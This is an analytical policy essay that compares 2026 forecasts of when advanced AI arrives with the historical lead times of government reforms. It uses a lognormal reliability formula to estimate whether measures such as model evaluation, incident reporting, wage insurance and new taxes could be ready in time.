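In late July 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was 3 September 2027. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the first "general" AI was 8 November 2030. Metaculus needs questions with clear yes-or-no answers, so it has to define general AI by specific tests. Sarma and colleagues point out that this makes the target narrower and easier to reach, which probably makes the dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

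The largest such survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, gives much later dates, but it is out of date because AI researchers answered it in 2023. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance that all labour would be automated by 2116. Those two outcomes sound almost the same, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. In a 2025 panel, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040, but this forecast is about AI's importance and gives no date for any particular ability.

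### From ability to jobs

Economists mostly forecast AI's effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, slightly above official forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the study, economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario.

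The economists also estimated that, with rapid AI progress, the share of US adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent to 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050 (reported in Wladawsky-Berger 2026). One percentage point is roughly 2.76 million people, so the drop by 2030 is about 10 million, though some of them would have retired anyway. Unemployment would rise only from 4 to 6 percent, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

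Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND distinguish three dates, the first being when an ability exists and the last when society measurably changes. The AI Futures Project forecasts the first, and the economists forecast the last. The AI Futures Project's forecasts therefore matter most for safety and security rules, for which Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan on the earlier of the plausible dates. The economists' forecasts are more relevant to support for workers. Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

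The advice that support for workers can wait until AI's effects on jobs are observed assumes that disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. They argue that AI's economic impact depends on how fast organisations can change, which is much slower than models improve. They cite the slow gains from electricity in factories. Hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to security, where practical obstacles can stop people from exploiting a dangerous AI capability.

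Others reply that AI needs no new factories, since companies can deliver it over the internet to computers that people already own. Revenue growth supports this view. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, and few technologies can have spread that fast.

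Revenue is still weak evidence about jobs, because a software company that spends ten times as much on AI may employ as many people as before. Growth this fast also cannot continue for long. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is weakest for AI research. A company that builds a superhuman researcher can put it to work the same day, without persuading a customer or a regulator. Research could therefore speed up in 2027 while most offices changed little. That would leave little time to set safety rules, but perhaps several more years to set up wage insurance.

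### How fast the forecasts move

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose forecast was then the earliest in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. By 10 November, 86 days later, he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast moved further. In August he gave a 50 percent chance that the automated coder, an easier threshold, would take until 2030 or later, so his median for the superhuman researcher is now at least two years earlier.

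Earlier forecasts moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's estimate for human-level AI went from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), his median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. The update cites new test results and a change of judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

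The group also compares AI progress with its AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the figure to 75 percent, and by November they thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Metaculus users changed their forecasts just as quickly. On 20 June 2026, their median date for weakly general AI was 23 June 2028. Five weeks later, the median had moved more than nine months earlier.

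A simple model from the group's August update shows why the dates are so sensitive. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, a gain of *u* − 1. The model assumes that this gain doubles every *D* months and that the automated coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast. The wait in months is then *D* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)). With Kokotajlo's estimates, *u* = 2 and *D* = 5, the gain has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the wait if one estimate is different.

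| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Source of the changed figure | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| 4 times | 5 months | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted for one unusually strong model | November 2027 |

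Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. Choosing between these two measurements of the same thing moves the forecast date by 20 months.

A government cannot change a reform's timetable that often. A five-year reform would span about 20 quarterly updates. Suppose a government began a four-year reform in January 2026, aiming to finish around the date by which Kokotajlo then gave even odds of an automated coder. By August it would have done about seven months of work, while his median had moved about two years closer. But a government that had relaxed when his estimate moved later, to 2030, would have been worse off, because it would have lost those seven months too.

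Whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters for reforms that take two or three years. A government starting one now would be ready for 2030 but not for 2027. California passed its AI law and put it into force in less than two years, and New Zealand introduced its sales tax in about the same time. Sarma and colleagues say the difference between the two dates matters little in practice. They are right about longer reforms such as Sweden's pension reform, which took more than eight years and would miss both dates.

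Sarma and colleagues more usefully suggest deciding in advance which events should prompt a review of the plan. Their examples are AI completing multi-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, since AI has already passed professional exams and other apparent milestones without much change in policy. Such a review can speed up a reform or narrow its scope without restarting it. Whether the reform is likely to be ready in time depends on all the time available.

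### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Threshold | Window or probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | 10 November 2026 |
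| Mowshowitz | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; something close to it likely by the end of 2028 without a slowdown | 18 November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 80% from January 2027 to April 2030; median November 2027 | 16 August 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 50% from September 2026 to November 2029; median September 2027 | Late July 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI | Median November 2030 | Late July 2026 |
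| Ord | Transformative AI | 80% from about 2029 to 2126; median 2038 | 2026, before METR's study |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% by 2030 | Published 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | 2023 |

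## Calculating whether a measure will be ready in time

Combining a lead time with a forecast window gives the chance that a measure will work before AI reaches the threshold that makes it necessary. The calculation requires a typical lead time and an estimate of how much lead times vary.

### The pooled cases

The table pools the dated reforms from the earlier sections, with medians by the Kaplan-Meier method.

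| Type of reform | Cases | Shortest lead time | Median | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and social insurance | 6 | 2 years 5 months (Universal Credit) | 5 years | 14 years 4 months (Medicare) |
| Taxes | 6 | 1 year 4 months (US wage withholding) | 7 years 5 months | 25 years 5 months (Australian goods and services tax) |
| Regulators | 4 | 2 years 1 month (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau) | 5 years | About 26 years (US food and drug law) |
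| AI laws and institutes | 4, one pending | 1 year 1 month (UK AI Security Institute) | 1 year 11 months | 4 years 11 months (EU AI Act) |
| All of the above | 20, one pending | 1 year 1 month | 5 years | About 26 years |
| Crisis responses | 5 | 2 weeks (US direct payments) | Under 6 weeks | 1 year 10 months (Department of Homeland Security) |

The sample is small and not random. Most of the reforms are famous, half are American, and 19 of the 20 eventually happened. The crisis responses have a separate row because they show how fast a government can act once an emergency is obvious, which is a poor guide to reforms that start before an emergency. For the two US benefit programmes among them, the count also starts only when the law passed. Adding all five crisis responses to the pool would lower its median by one month.

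The medians for single types of reform are sensitive to how individual cases are dated. According to a Social Security Administration timeline, the programme paid its first one-time lump sums in 1937, three years before regular monthly pensions. If those payments count as first operation, the lead time of the Social Security Act falls from five years to about two, and the median for the six pension and social insurance reforms falls to 2 years 8 months. The pooled median stays at five years. It is more sensitive to unfinished cases, and adding the Social Security reform that has been pending since 1999 raises it to almost seven years.

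Of the finished reforms in the pool, 18 needed a law, and these took a median of about a year and a half to enact, not counting preparation before the bill. That is compatible with Tompson's finding that preparation and adoption together took two years or more.

### The formula

Let *L* be the time from now until the measure first works, and *T* the time from now until AI reaches the threshold. The measure is ready in time if *L* is smaller than *T*. Engineers make the same kind of comparison when they calculate the chance that the strength of a bridge or machine part exceeds the load on it. They call this stress-strength reliability, which *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) defines as the probability that one random quantity is smaller than another. Here *L* corresponds to the load and *T* to the strength.

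Both times are uncertain, and both can run very late but cannot be less than zero. A lognormal distribution has that shape. It means that the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. If *L* and *T* are lognormal and independent of each other, then

chance of being ready = Φ( (ln *m*ₜ − ln *m*ₗ) / √(*s*ₗ² + *s*ₜ²) )

- *m*ₗ is the median lead time, and *m*ₜ is the median time to the threshold. Both are in years.
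- ln is the natural logarithm.
- *s*ₗ and *s*ₜ are the log-spreads, the standard deviations of ln *L* and ln *T*. They measure how uncertain each time is.
- Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(−1) is 16 percent.

The formula comes from the difference ln *T* − ln *L*, which is above zero if the measure is ready in time. That difference also follows a bell curve, centred at ln *m*ₜ − ln *m*ₗ. Its variance is *s*ₗ² + *s*ₜ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the centre by the square root of the variance gives its distance from zero in standard deviations, and Φ turns that distance into a probability.

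A log-spread of *s* means that about two thirds of outcomes lie between the median divided by e^*s* and the median multiplied by e^*s*, where e is about 2.718. The 19 finished reforms have a log-spread of about 1.0, so about two thirds of them should have taken between 1.8 and 13.6 years, and 13 of them did.

A government that knows what kind of reform it wants, and knows its own parliament, should be less uncertain than that. The worked cases below assume a log-spread of 0.6. For a reform with a median lead time of eight years, this means an 80 percent chance that it takes between 3.7 and 17 years. A log-spread of 0.6 may be too low, because the auditors' counts for 58 US workplace safety standards imply about 0.8, even though those standards all came from one agency.

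### Four worked cases

One reform has a median lead time of eight years, similar to Sweden's pension reform. The other has a median of one year, similar to the British institute.

The wide forecast window has a median of 12 years and a log-spread of 1.37, which roughly fits the forecast in Toby Ord's essay for Forethought. The short window has a median of 1.1 years, which puts even odds at about the end of 2027. That date is the middle of the range Lifland and colleagues gave for AI able to automate all white-collar work. The short window's log-spread of 1.0 is an assumption, and gives an 80 percent interval of about four months to four years.

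For the eight-year reform and Ord's window, the numerator is ln 12 − ln 8 = 0.405 and the denominator is √(0.6² + 1.37²) = 1.496. Dividing gives 0.271, and Φ(0.271) is 61 percent.

| Median lead time | Ord's window (median 12 years) | Short window (median 1.1 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 61% | 4% |
| 1 year | 95% | 53% |

The fit to Ord's window matches its median and relative width, but its 80 percent range is 2 to 69 years, while his is 3 to 100. It also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 26 percent, compared with his estimate of about 20 percent. A median of 17.3 years would match both ends of his range and come closer to his five-year figure. With that median, the eight-year reform has a 70 percent chance of being ready in time, so the 61 percent figure is somewhat pessimistic as a reading of Ord.

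The assumed spread of the short window matters mainly for the slow reform. Changing it to 0.5 or 1.5 moves the eight-year reform's chance of being ready in time to 1 or 11 percent, respectively, but the one-year reform's chance stays between 52 and 55 percent.

The lognormal shape could also be wrong. The exponential distribution is a very different choice, under which an unfinished reform has the same chance of finishing in the next year however long it has already run. The chance of being ready is then *m*ₜ / (*m*ₜ + *m*ₗ), which gives 60 and 92 percent under Ord's window, and 12 and 52 percent under the short one. Three of the four results barely change, but the 4 percent triples to 12, so it is better read as "unlikely" than as a measured figure.

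### Results for the pooled medians

The next table uses the medians and the log-spread of 1.0 from the pooled cases. Its last row covers a reform that has already become law, and uses the median implementation time of the 19 finished reforms, which was ten months.

| Reform | Median lead time | Ord's window | Short window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 7 years 5 months | 61% | 9% |
| Pensions and social insurance, regulators, or the whole pool | 5 years | 70% | 14% |
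| AI laws and institutes | 1 year 11 months | 86% | 35% |
| Any reform, once the law has passed | 10 months | 94% | 58% |

Under the short window, having the law in place raises the chance that the measure will be ready in time from 14 to 58 percent. No other change in the table raises it as much, though carrying out a law took more than two and a half years in four of the 19 cases.

If a reform is likely to be late, greater uncertainty about its lead time raises the estimated chance that it will be ready in time. With a log-spread of 0.6, a five-year reform has only a 10 percent chance of being ready in time under the short window. The wider spread raises this to 14 percent because it makes finishing within a year more likely.

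All these figures apply only to reforms that eventually succeed. Nobody knows what share of serious proposals do, but if it were seven in ten, the 70 percent chance for a five-year reform would fall to 49 percent.

### The latest start date for a chosen chance

A government can also choose the chance it wants of having a measure ready in time, then use the formula to work out how long the reform can take. The longest median lead time that gives this chance is *m*ₜ divided by e^(*z* × √(*s*ₗ² + *s*ₜ²)), where Φ(*z*) equals the chosen chance. For an 80 percent chance, *z* is 0.84.

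With a lead-time spread of 0.6 and Ord's window, a measure needs a median lead time of at most 3.4 years to have an 80 percent chance of being ready in time. A one-year measure could wait about two and a half years, until around mid-2029. The eight-year reform needed to start years ago. If the government would accept a 60 percent chance, the eight-year reform would have to start now.

Under the short window, a measure needs a median lead time of five months to have an 80 percent chance of being ready in time. Of the pooled reforms, only emergency payments were that fast.

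### Is it worth starting now?

A government may still have reason to start a reform that is unlikely to be ready in time, because waiting lowers the chance further. Suppose the eight-year reform starts in December 2028 instead of December 2026. A simple way to allow for the delay is to add two years to the median lead time. The top of the fraction becomes ln 12 − ln 10 = 0.182, and the chance falls from 61 to about 55 percent. Starting now therefore raises the chance of being ready by about 6 percentage points compared with waiting two years.

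Let *p* be the chance that the measure will be ready in time if the government starts now, and *q* the chance if the government waits. Let *B* be the loss from being late, and *C* the extra cost of starting now instead of later, which includes spending the money sooner and perhaps having to redo the design.

- Starting now has an expected cost of *C* + (1 − *p*) × *B*.
- Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *B*.

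Starting now is cheaper if (*p* − *q*) × *B*, the gain in probability times the loss from being late, is greater than *C*, the extra cost of starting early. With a gain of 6 percentage points, *B* must be at least about 17 times *C*, since 1 / 0.06 is 16.7. If starting two years early costs an extra 30 million, it is cheaper overall when being late would cost more than about 500 million.

| Median lead time | Window | Ready if started now | Ready if started in two years | How many times the cost the loss must be |
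|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Ord's | 61% | 55% | 17 |
| 1 year | Ord's | 95% | 82% | 8 |
| 8 years | Short | 4% | 3% | More than 40 |
| 1 year | Short | 53% | 19% | 3 |

Adding the delay to the median is an approximation, but an exact calculation changes the chances after a delay by at most about four percentage points and does not change the pattern. Delay lowers the chance of being ready in time most when the lead time is close to the time available, so the slowest reforms don't always gain the most from an early start. Under the short window, waiting two years cuts the one-year measure's chance from even to about one in five. An eight-year reform will probably be late whenever it starts.

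A government that cannot choose between the windows should average the chances of being ready within each one, rather than average the dates. If it gives each window equal weight, the eight-year reform has a 33 percent chance of being ready and the one-year measure has a 74 percent chance. The loss has to be about 27 times the cost to justify the slow reform, but only about four times the cost to justify the fast one.

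Estimating *B* and *C* is harder than the arithmetic. For tests of dangerous AI abilities, Sarma and colleagues argue that the losses from being caught unprepared are substantially larger than those from building evaluation capacity too soon, but they don't estimate the ratio. A ratio of three seems plausible for a testing team, since its main cost is salaries. A ratio of 27 or more for an eight-year pension reform would need a proper estimate, although many such reforms are worth having even if AI has no effect on jobs.

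The rule also doesn't account for what the government might learn by waiting. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that this matters little because the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events arrive, when it will be too late for anything but hasty reactions. But forecasts do change, as they did in 2026. Waiting is more reasonable when the early stages are expensive. If they are cheap, a government can start and then stop if the forecasts move later.

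### If the two times affect each other

The formula treats the lead time and the arrival of AI as unrelated, but a visible deadline can speed up a reform. The threat of missed pension payments did so in the United States in 1983. The report of the National Commission on Social Security Reform (1983) lists two extensions of the commission's deadline, the first of 15 days and the second to 20 January 1983. *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, by Svahn and Ross, reports that the law came exactly three months after the recommendations.

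Suppose that lead times tend to be short when the time available is short, with a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms. The sum under the square root then shrinks by 2 × 0.5 × *s*ₗ × *s*ₜ. The eight-year reform's chance of being ready in time rises from 61 to 63 percent under Ord's window but falls from 4 to 1 percent under the short window. It falls because success under the short window mostly depends on the government being unusually fast and AI being unusually slow, and the correlation makes that combination rarer.

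The correlation does not change the median lead time of eight years, but a real emergency could shorten it. Halving it to four years would raise the chance of being ready in time under the short window from 4 to 13 percent, so even at that speed a government would probably be late.

Governments and companies can also delay the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a response slower than AI's progress need not fail, because developers can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause in frontier development, followed by an international agreement.

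If a pause added two years to the short window, the one-year measure's chance of being ready in time would rise from 53 to 96 percent, while the eight-year reform's would rise only from 4 to 12 percent. A short pause therefore helps a government far more if it has measures it can finish during the pause. A pause imposed by law would also have its own lead time, which the calculation has to include.

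### More than one threshold, and more than one measure

A single *T* is a simplification, because AI could automate AI research before it automates all white-collar work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers which problems people could leave for advanced AI to help with later. It lists problems that arise early, chances to act that close early, and time lags as separate considerations. The formula measures the time lag, which has to be compared with the date by which the measure is needed.

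In the short window, if people started losing work five years after the threshold, an eight-year wage insurance reform would have a 37 percent chance of being ready instead of 4 percent. Choosing the wrong event can therefore matter more than any other assumption.

Five years is only an example, and the lag could be much shorter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that society would have less time to adapt if automated research sharply accelerated AI progress. A planner who expects such an acceleration should use a short lag or none.

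Measures can also depend on each other. Suppose wage insurance needs a new levy, each takes a median of eight years, and the two lead times are independent. Under Ord's window, each has a 61 percent chance of being ready in time, and the chance that both are ready is 52 percent. Multiplying the individual chances gives only 37 percent, which is too low because both measures face the same deadline, so a late threshold makes both more likely to be ready.

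### Partly ready, or late

The formula counts a measure as either ready or not, but many reforms take effect in stages, as automatic enrolment did in Britain. The Pensions Policy Institute explains that the staged start let the government test enrolment on large employers and gave smaller employers and their support services time to prepare.

Suppose work on a similar reform began now, with Britain's times as medians (6 years 11 months to the start and 13 years 4 months to full contributions) and a log-spread of 0.6. Under Ord's window, the reform would have a 64 percent chance of starting before the threshold and a 47 percent chance of reaching full effect by then. A planner should run the calculation for the stage that people will need. Some reforms have no obvious stage to choose. The rise in the US retirement age, for example, pauses at 66 for 11 years, according to the Social Security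 Administration's *Retirement Age*.

A measure that might be late can still be worth starting. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of writing a book about AI, which he thinks takes about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at one in five. Even if the book would then be worthless, it keeps 80 percent of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. He concludes that people working on AI risk probably neglect projects that take five years or more.

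If a late measure keeps a share *r* of its value, the loss from being late is only (1 − *r*) × *B*. When *r* is one half, a gain of 6 points justifies an early start only if *B* is at least about 33 times *C*. If a reform would still be useful when late, there is therefore less reason to hurry, but more reason to do the reform at all.

How much a late measure still helps depends on the measure. A rule requiring tests before release does nothing about a dangerous model that is already public, though it covers the next one. Wage insurance that starts two years late misses the first people to lose their jobs but helps everyone after them. Reserves can also reduce the harm from delay. Sundén reports that Sweden's reserve funds held about five years' worth of benefits when the country passed its pension reform in 1998. Some further delay would therefore not have stopped anyone's pension.

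## Which measures to start now, and in what form

Proposals for dealing with AI's effects are usually ordered by how severe the effects are. Anthropic's framework has one tier of measures for unemployment of about 5 percent, another for about 10 percent and a third for unemployment above any past peak. Anthropic leaves new taxes to the third tier and is not yet ready to advocate a particular tax. But new taxes had a median lead time of seven years and five months, the longest of any type of reform in the pooled cases. A government that worked through the tiers in order would start its slowest reforms last, and might not collect the revenue until years after it was needed.

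The table groups eleven measures by the event they have to precede. Some of the times start only when the law passes, so they understate how long the whole reform would take.

| Needed before | Measure | Closest past case | Slowest stage | Can begin without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities exist | Incident reporting | US aviation near-miss reports: about a year | Persuading companies to report | A confidential voluntary channel |
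| | Independent evaluation of models | UK AI Security Institute: 1 year 1 month | Hiring specialists and getting access | A test team and access agreements |
| | Emergency powers | OSHA's emergency standards: courts blocked five of the first nine, at least in part | Proving the danger to a court | Draft orders, rehearsals, gathering evidence |
| | Statutory AI regulator | UK embryo research regulator: 7 years 1 month | Agreeing on limits and passing the law | Voluntary inspections |
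| People lose work | Direct payments | US payments of 2020: 2 weeks from the law | Finding the money, if payments continue | Finding people missing from tax records |
| | Longer unemployment benefits | US pandemic benefits: 25 to 50 days from the law, on average | Changing old computer systems | Replacing those systems |
| | Wage insurance | US scheme for older workers hurt by imports: 1 year from the law | Passing the law | Trial calculations on past earnings |
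| Income shifts to owners | Higher rates on capital income | US tax cut of 1964: 13 months in Congress, 8 days to start | Passing the law | Drafting and costing |
| | Tax on computing power | US windfall tax on oil: about a year | Defining what to tax | Testing ways to measure it |
| | Consumption tax | Australia: 25 years 5 months, the last 1 year 11 months from the final plan | Finding a plan that can pass | Modelling who would pay |
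| | Public investment fund | Norway's oil fund: about 13 years | Finding money to invest | Writing the investment rules |

### Safety measures

Within a year, governments could set up a channel for AI developers to report near misses, and keep it separate from any office that can fine them. Aviation adopted a similar arrangement after an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach, but nobody had warned the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration soon began asking for reports of near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the collection in April 1976. An AI company could still stay silent about its worst incidents, which is why California made reports of critical ones compulsory.

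Model evaluation can start just as quickly, as it did at the British institute, but an institute without legal powers depends on companies for access to their models. A short law that only grants this access would probably pass sooner than one that also sets up a regulator. California's experience supports this, since its bill passed after the sponsor removed the most disputed parts. In the meantime, a voluntary body can do some of a regulator's work, as one did for British embryo research for six years.

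Emergency powers have to be in law before the emergency. Some already are, such as the 1950 defence production law that President Biden's 2023 order relied on to require reporting of large training runs. But powers written for other purposes are easier to challenge, and a government using them against AI would need test results that persuade a judge, so the evaluation team has to be set up first.

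### Support for workers

Unemployment insurance already exists, which gives it an advantage over every new scheme. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that it pays people whatever the reason they lost their jobs, so officials don't have to decide whether AI was to blame. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, Martha Gimbel argues for building on it.

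In most US states, unemployment insurance replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Someone who has to learn a new occupation may need longer. Whether longer benefits discourage people from looking for work is disputed. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that people search harder as their benefits run out, while Anthropic cites studies of the 2008 recession and the pandemic in which extensions did little to reduce job search. Both findings can be true. When jobs are scarce, searching harder mostly changes which applicant gets the job. That is a reason to offer longer benefits during mass layoffs and shorter ones in normal times.

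Unemployment insurance also stops when a person takes a new job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference. In 2002 Congress added a version to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a 1962 programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. From 2003, this wage insurance paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. According to research that Dynan and colleagues cite, eligible workers were more likely to find work, and their long-run earnings were about the same as those of similar workers who were not eligible. This partly answers the worry that the subsidy traps people in bad jobs. But the evidence covers only workers displaced by trade, who could move to industries that imports had not hurt. Workers may have fewer such options after broad automation.

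President Obama proposed a general version of wage insurance in January 2016, and it is still pending almost 11 years later. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Robert Litan supported the idea and presented it as something both parties might accept. He has now published a costed scheme for workers displaced by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The US has years of design work to draw on, so it needs a vote more than another commission.

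Direct payments are the reverse case. The US tax agency can send money within weeks, but funding the payments every year is harder. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending outside defence and interest. If average incomes grew by 5 percent a year, a fixed payment would also lose half its value relative to them in about 14 years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests linking the payment to national output or the stock of capital.

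Google DeepMind's economists have looked for cheaper ways to cover everyone. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and welfare, their feasibility, and how well they hold up across scenarios. A separate DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 policies using an automated multi-agent method. Its phased "least regret" strategy centres on a negative income tax, backed by targeted industrial policy.

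A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and tapers off as they earn more. Suppose the full payment is $12,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payment ends at $24,000. This costs far less than paying everyone, but the government has to know what people earn, and to pay monthly it needs monthly figures. Universal Credit works in much the same way, and its timetable stretched to almost 13 years. A policy that causes little regret once it works can still take a long time to build, so the income records are the part to start now.

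### Taxes and a public fund

Dynan and colleagues model how federal debt would change if the gains from AI went to capital. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year for 30 years and all the added income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. This lowers federal debt by 49 percent of GDP compared with what it would otherwise be. If the same people received the income as a mix of wages and profits, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP. The reduction is smaller in the first case because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on the new capital income and 25.9 percent on the mix.

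The quickest response is to raise the rates of existing taxes on profits, capital gains and inheritances, which needs no new tax office. But capital can move abroad, and higher taxes reduce investment. A consumption tax collects from owners of capital when they spend, and 37 of the 38 OECD countries already have a value-added tax. The United States doesn't, and would have to introduce one from scratch, which took Australia 25 years.

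Taxes on AI would involve far fewer taxpayers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to tax AI in two steps. While people are still the main consumers, a government could tax the tokens that AI companies sell them. If AI systems became major users of the economy's resources, it could tax computing power instead. A government could therefore spend years building a token tax and then have to replace it with a tax on computing power.

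Besides raising revenue, such a tax could discourage excessive automation. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but much of the harm from their lost spending falls on other companies. Each company therefore automates more than is good for companies as a group. In the model, a tax on automation fully corrects this. Retraining workers and giving them shares partly correct it, while a basic income or a tax on capital income leaves the incentive unchanged. The model leaves out the cost of administering the tax. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as automation, and hiring records would not show the jobs a company had never created.

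With a public investment fund, the state would own shares on behalf of citizens. Dynan and colleagues think ownership would survive a change of government better than a tax rate, and that companies would find it harder to avoid paying shareholders than paying tax. In Norway, an official committee suggested an oil fund in 1983 and parliament created it in 1990, but the government ran deficits and made no deposit until 1996. The US government also runs deficits, so it would have to raise taxes or borrow to buy shares, and borrowing would be a bet that the shares will return more than the interest.

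Two of the main sources of these ideas, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have money at stake. Anthropic acknowledges that token and computing taxes would cut its revenue and profits, and still wants them studied. But the same list calls for faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would benefit it directly. Google DeepMind is part of one of the largest AI companies. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* raises a different doubt, that lasting social bargains tend to come from pressure by the people affected rather than offers by the powerful. The proposals may still be right, but these are good reasons to look hardest at what the companies would postpone, such as the taxes in Anthropic's framework.

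### Wait, start small or legislate a trigger

Dynan and colleagues set out three courses for a government that does not know what AI will do.

The first option is to wait until the effects are clearer, then aim policy at the problems that appear. The second is to adopt, on a small scale, measures that would be useful in several scenarios, and expand them if necessary. Their examples are a modernised form of Trade Adjustment Assistance and modest public purchases of shares. The third, a variant of the second, is to pass a law now that brings a measure into force automatically when, say, unemployment stays above a set level or capital's share of income rises past a set level.

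The warning against waiting comes from the "China shock", the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched. Employment in the worst-hit places later recovered, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs, and few of those who had lost work got it back. In one of the AI scenarios, job losses affect 3 million people at any given time.

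The China shock also weakens the case for the second course. A small programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, had existed for 38 years by 2000, but Congress did not expand it enough to prevent the damage. The 2025 Anthropic list includes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for a similar AI programme that would start at about $700 million a year, roughly what the trade programme cost. Spread over 3 million people, that is about $230 each. Mittal and Manning would include ways to expand the programme, without which a small start is worth little.

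Dynan and colleagues also warn that waiting could close off some options. If AI makes capital owners much richer, they will have more power to block taxes on capital by the time the evidence is conclusive. This seems right for taxes and public ownership, but less so for unemployment insurance, which would gain supporters as more people needed it. The warning suggests legislating early on measures that take money from those likely to gain most from AI, even if the rates start low.

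### The case for waiting

Waiting has advantages, several of which the record of reform supports. The most obvious is avoiding early rules that target the wrong technology. The first draft of the EU's AI Act largely missed general-purpose models, and a token tax could become outdated just as badly. It is also uncertain whether the disruption will be temporary or lasting. Anthropic says some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, by tying income more closely to employment when that tie needs loosening.

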